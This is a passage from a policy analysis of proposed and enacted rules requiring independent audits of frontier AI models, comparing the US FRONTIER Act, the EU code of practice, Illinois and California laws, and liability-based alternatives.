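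The bill would also protect licensed assessors from nearly all lawsuits after a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over deaths or serious injuries caused by an assessor's wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. French courts, by contrast, held TÜV Rheinland liable for negligence after the breast implant fraud. The protection is understandable, because no small testing firm could insure against a trillion-dollar claim. But the main penalty for careless work would be losing a licence, and the government would have to be willing to revoke it.

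The bill would bar states from enforcing new duties on developers concerning outside audits of catastrophic risk, so it would probably displace the Illinois requirement. California's register might survive because it regulates auditors and creates no duty for developers. The stronger assessment could also be delayed, because the largest developers would not need it until a year after the government had licensed an assessor with capacity to take on more work.

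The bill had not become law by early December 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to introduce it again.

### Europe's code and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". This requirement covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined when the code came out. The act's duties also apply to companies that do not sign, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026.

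Signatories commit to having qualified outside evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests, with two exceptions. The first applies if the signatory can show that the model is about as safe as, or safer than, a suitable earlier model. The second applies if the signatory looked early for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

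The first exception saves effort on minor updates, but it depends on the developer's own comparison. If a new model can do something dangerous that the developer's tests miss, the developer will wrongly conclude that the model qualifies for the exception, and no outsider will assess it. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it weakens the incentive to train and pay more of them, since a company that fails to find one does not break its commitment.

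Under the code, the evaluator tests the model, and the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable and reports its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office. An outside result can therefore influence the decision without binding the company. The code also commits signatories not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test a released model in good faith and publish their findings. Those researchers could otherwise lose their accounts or be sued.

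The think tank interface argued that the code should include outside evaluation, provided evaluators protect commercial secrets. It also wanted the EU and national governments to fund more assessors through grants and competitions, and to consider expanding their own testing bodies. More assessors would make the second exception harder to use.

### Liability as a reward and as a threat

In 2025, the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a different bargain in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The government would authorise private bodies to certify developers that choose to take part, and in return those developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. California dropped a similar safe harbour from SB 813. Ball later advised on *Trust but Verify* and has since joined OpenAI.

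Ball's proposal is attractive because the private bodies could hire specialists and revise their standards faster than a legislature can. Developers would also have a financial reason to accept scrutiny, so the government would not have to force them. But Partnoy's objection to credit ratings also applies here, since developers would pay for the legal protection even if the certificate were no evidence of safety. The proposal therefore depends on the government being able to recognise lax certifiers and willing to act against them.

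One alternative is to drop certification and let injured people sue. The law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan has argued that liability alone can discourage developers from investigating risks. Test results that reveal a danger are evidence that the company knew about it, whereas a company that never tested can argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

The strength of this argument depends on what a repair costs. Suppose a flaw would cause $100 million of harm, and a court would hold the developer liable 30% of the time if it had not known of the flaw and 90% of the time if it had. Not knowing then costs the company $30 million on average. If a repair costs $20 million, the company saves money by finding and fixing the flaw. If a repair costs $60 million, the company saves money by not looking, although society would gain $40 million from the repair. Liability alone therefore works worst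 for problems that are expensive to fix, and the most serious risks from AI may well be among them.

Courts can reduce the problem by treating a failure to test as careless in itself, but they would need to know what a reasonable developer tests for. Unlike the old patent duty, a required assessment makes every covered developer look for safety risks.

Requiring assessments does not remove developers' fear of creating evidence that could be used against them. The FRONTIER Act would exempt assessors' reports from public-records requests but would not bar their use in lawsuits, and Illinois requires developers to publish redacted audits. Company lawyers will therefore have reason to press for mild wording, as they did with patent opinions. Legislators could reduce that pressure by keeping a finding out of court if the developer fixed the problem promptly, but victims would then lose evidence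 about harm that had already happened.

### Cost, auditors and secrets

Some of the companies that would have to undergo audits support requiring them. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois bill, which passed the state's House 110 to 0 and its Senate 52 to 5. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, OpenAI also endorsed the FRONTIER Act's outside audits in September 2026, its first support for a federal requirement of this kind, but did not endorse the rest of the bill.

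A developer that already works with outside assessors can gain from a law that requires its rivals to do the same. An Anthropic representative described the Illinois act as a baseline for every leading developer. A single federal rule would also spare companies a different audit in each state. These motives do not make the policy a bad one, but they are a reason to look closely at which version a company supports, because an audit of its own plan is much easier to accept than a judgement that could stop a release.

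Trade groups whose members include other large technology companies opposed the Illinois bill. Cost is the weakest of the possible objections. A thorough audit might cost $1 million, a rough figure from the proposal for AI Assurance Levels. That is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company the bill covers. A developer that spends $1 billion on AI over three years would spend 0.3% of that on three such audits. Staff time and delayed releases could cost more, but the thresholds exempt start-ups.

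The shortage of auditors is a more serious problem. According to Akerman, the Computer and Communications Industry Association complained that Illinois had not established the necessary standards or identified qualified evaluators, and warned of "process for process's sake". It wanted the state to study the question first, as Virginia and Connecticut did. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, replied that a market was developing that included large accounting firms.

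Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to have experience employing or hiring people with expertise in frontier AI safety. Accounting firms know how to test whether a company follows its procedures, so they could probably do much of a compliance audit with a few specialists. They would be far less suited to deciding whether a threshold for biological risk is too high. The shortage of suitable assessors is therefore a stronger argument against rushing the FRONTIER Act's second assessment than against the Illinois audit. Unlike the EU code, Illinois makes no exception for a developer that cannot find a suitable auditor by 2028.

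The Center for Democracy and Technology, which sets out eight conditions for effective outside assessment, points to difficulties that more assessors would not solve. Assessors cannot easily predict how people will use or misuse a general-purpose system in different settings, and experts disagree about which risks matter most. A law can name the risks to assess, as the American texts do by concentrating on catastrophes, but auditors may then overlook more common harms. For example, a developer could receive a favourable report in Illinois while its chatbot gave dangerous medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time.

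Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, objected that companies would have to expose sensitive systems to untested auditors. A stolen model or a leaked description of its weaknesses could indeed help criminals as well as rivals. Illinois's restrictions on copying and note-taking address this danger but make audits harder to verify, because an auditor who may not keep notes cannot easily show a second auditor how it reached its conclusion. California's ten-year retention rule for supporting documents instead favors verification. A secure archive on the developer's premises, open to later auditors and the state, would serve both security and verification better than a ban on notes, provided the developer could not alter it.

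Opponents could also challenge the Illinois act in court by arguing that it compels companies to speak, uses terms that are too vague or burdens trade between states. Akerman thinks the act is fairly well placed to survive, partly because it requires companies to disclose facts about their procedures and does not regulate the content of their models. This limit also keeps the act's auditors from ruling on whether a model is safe. Akerman does not expect courts to give the act serious attention before the middle of 2027.
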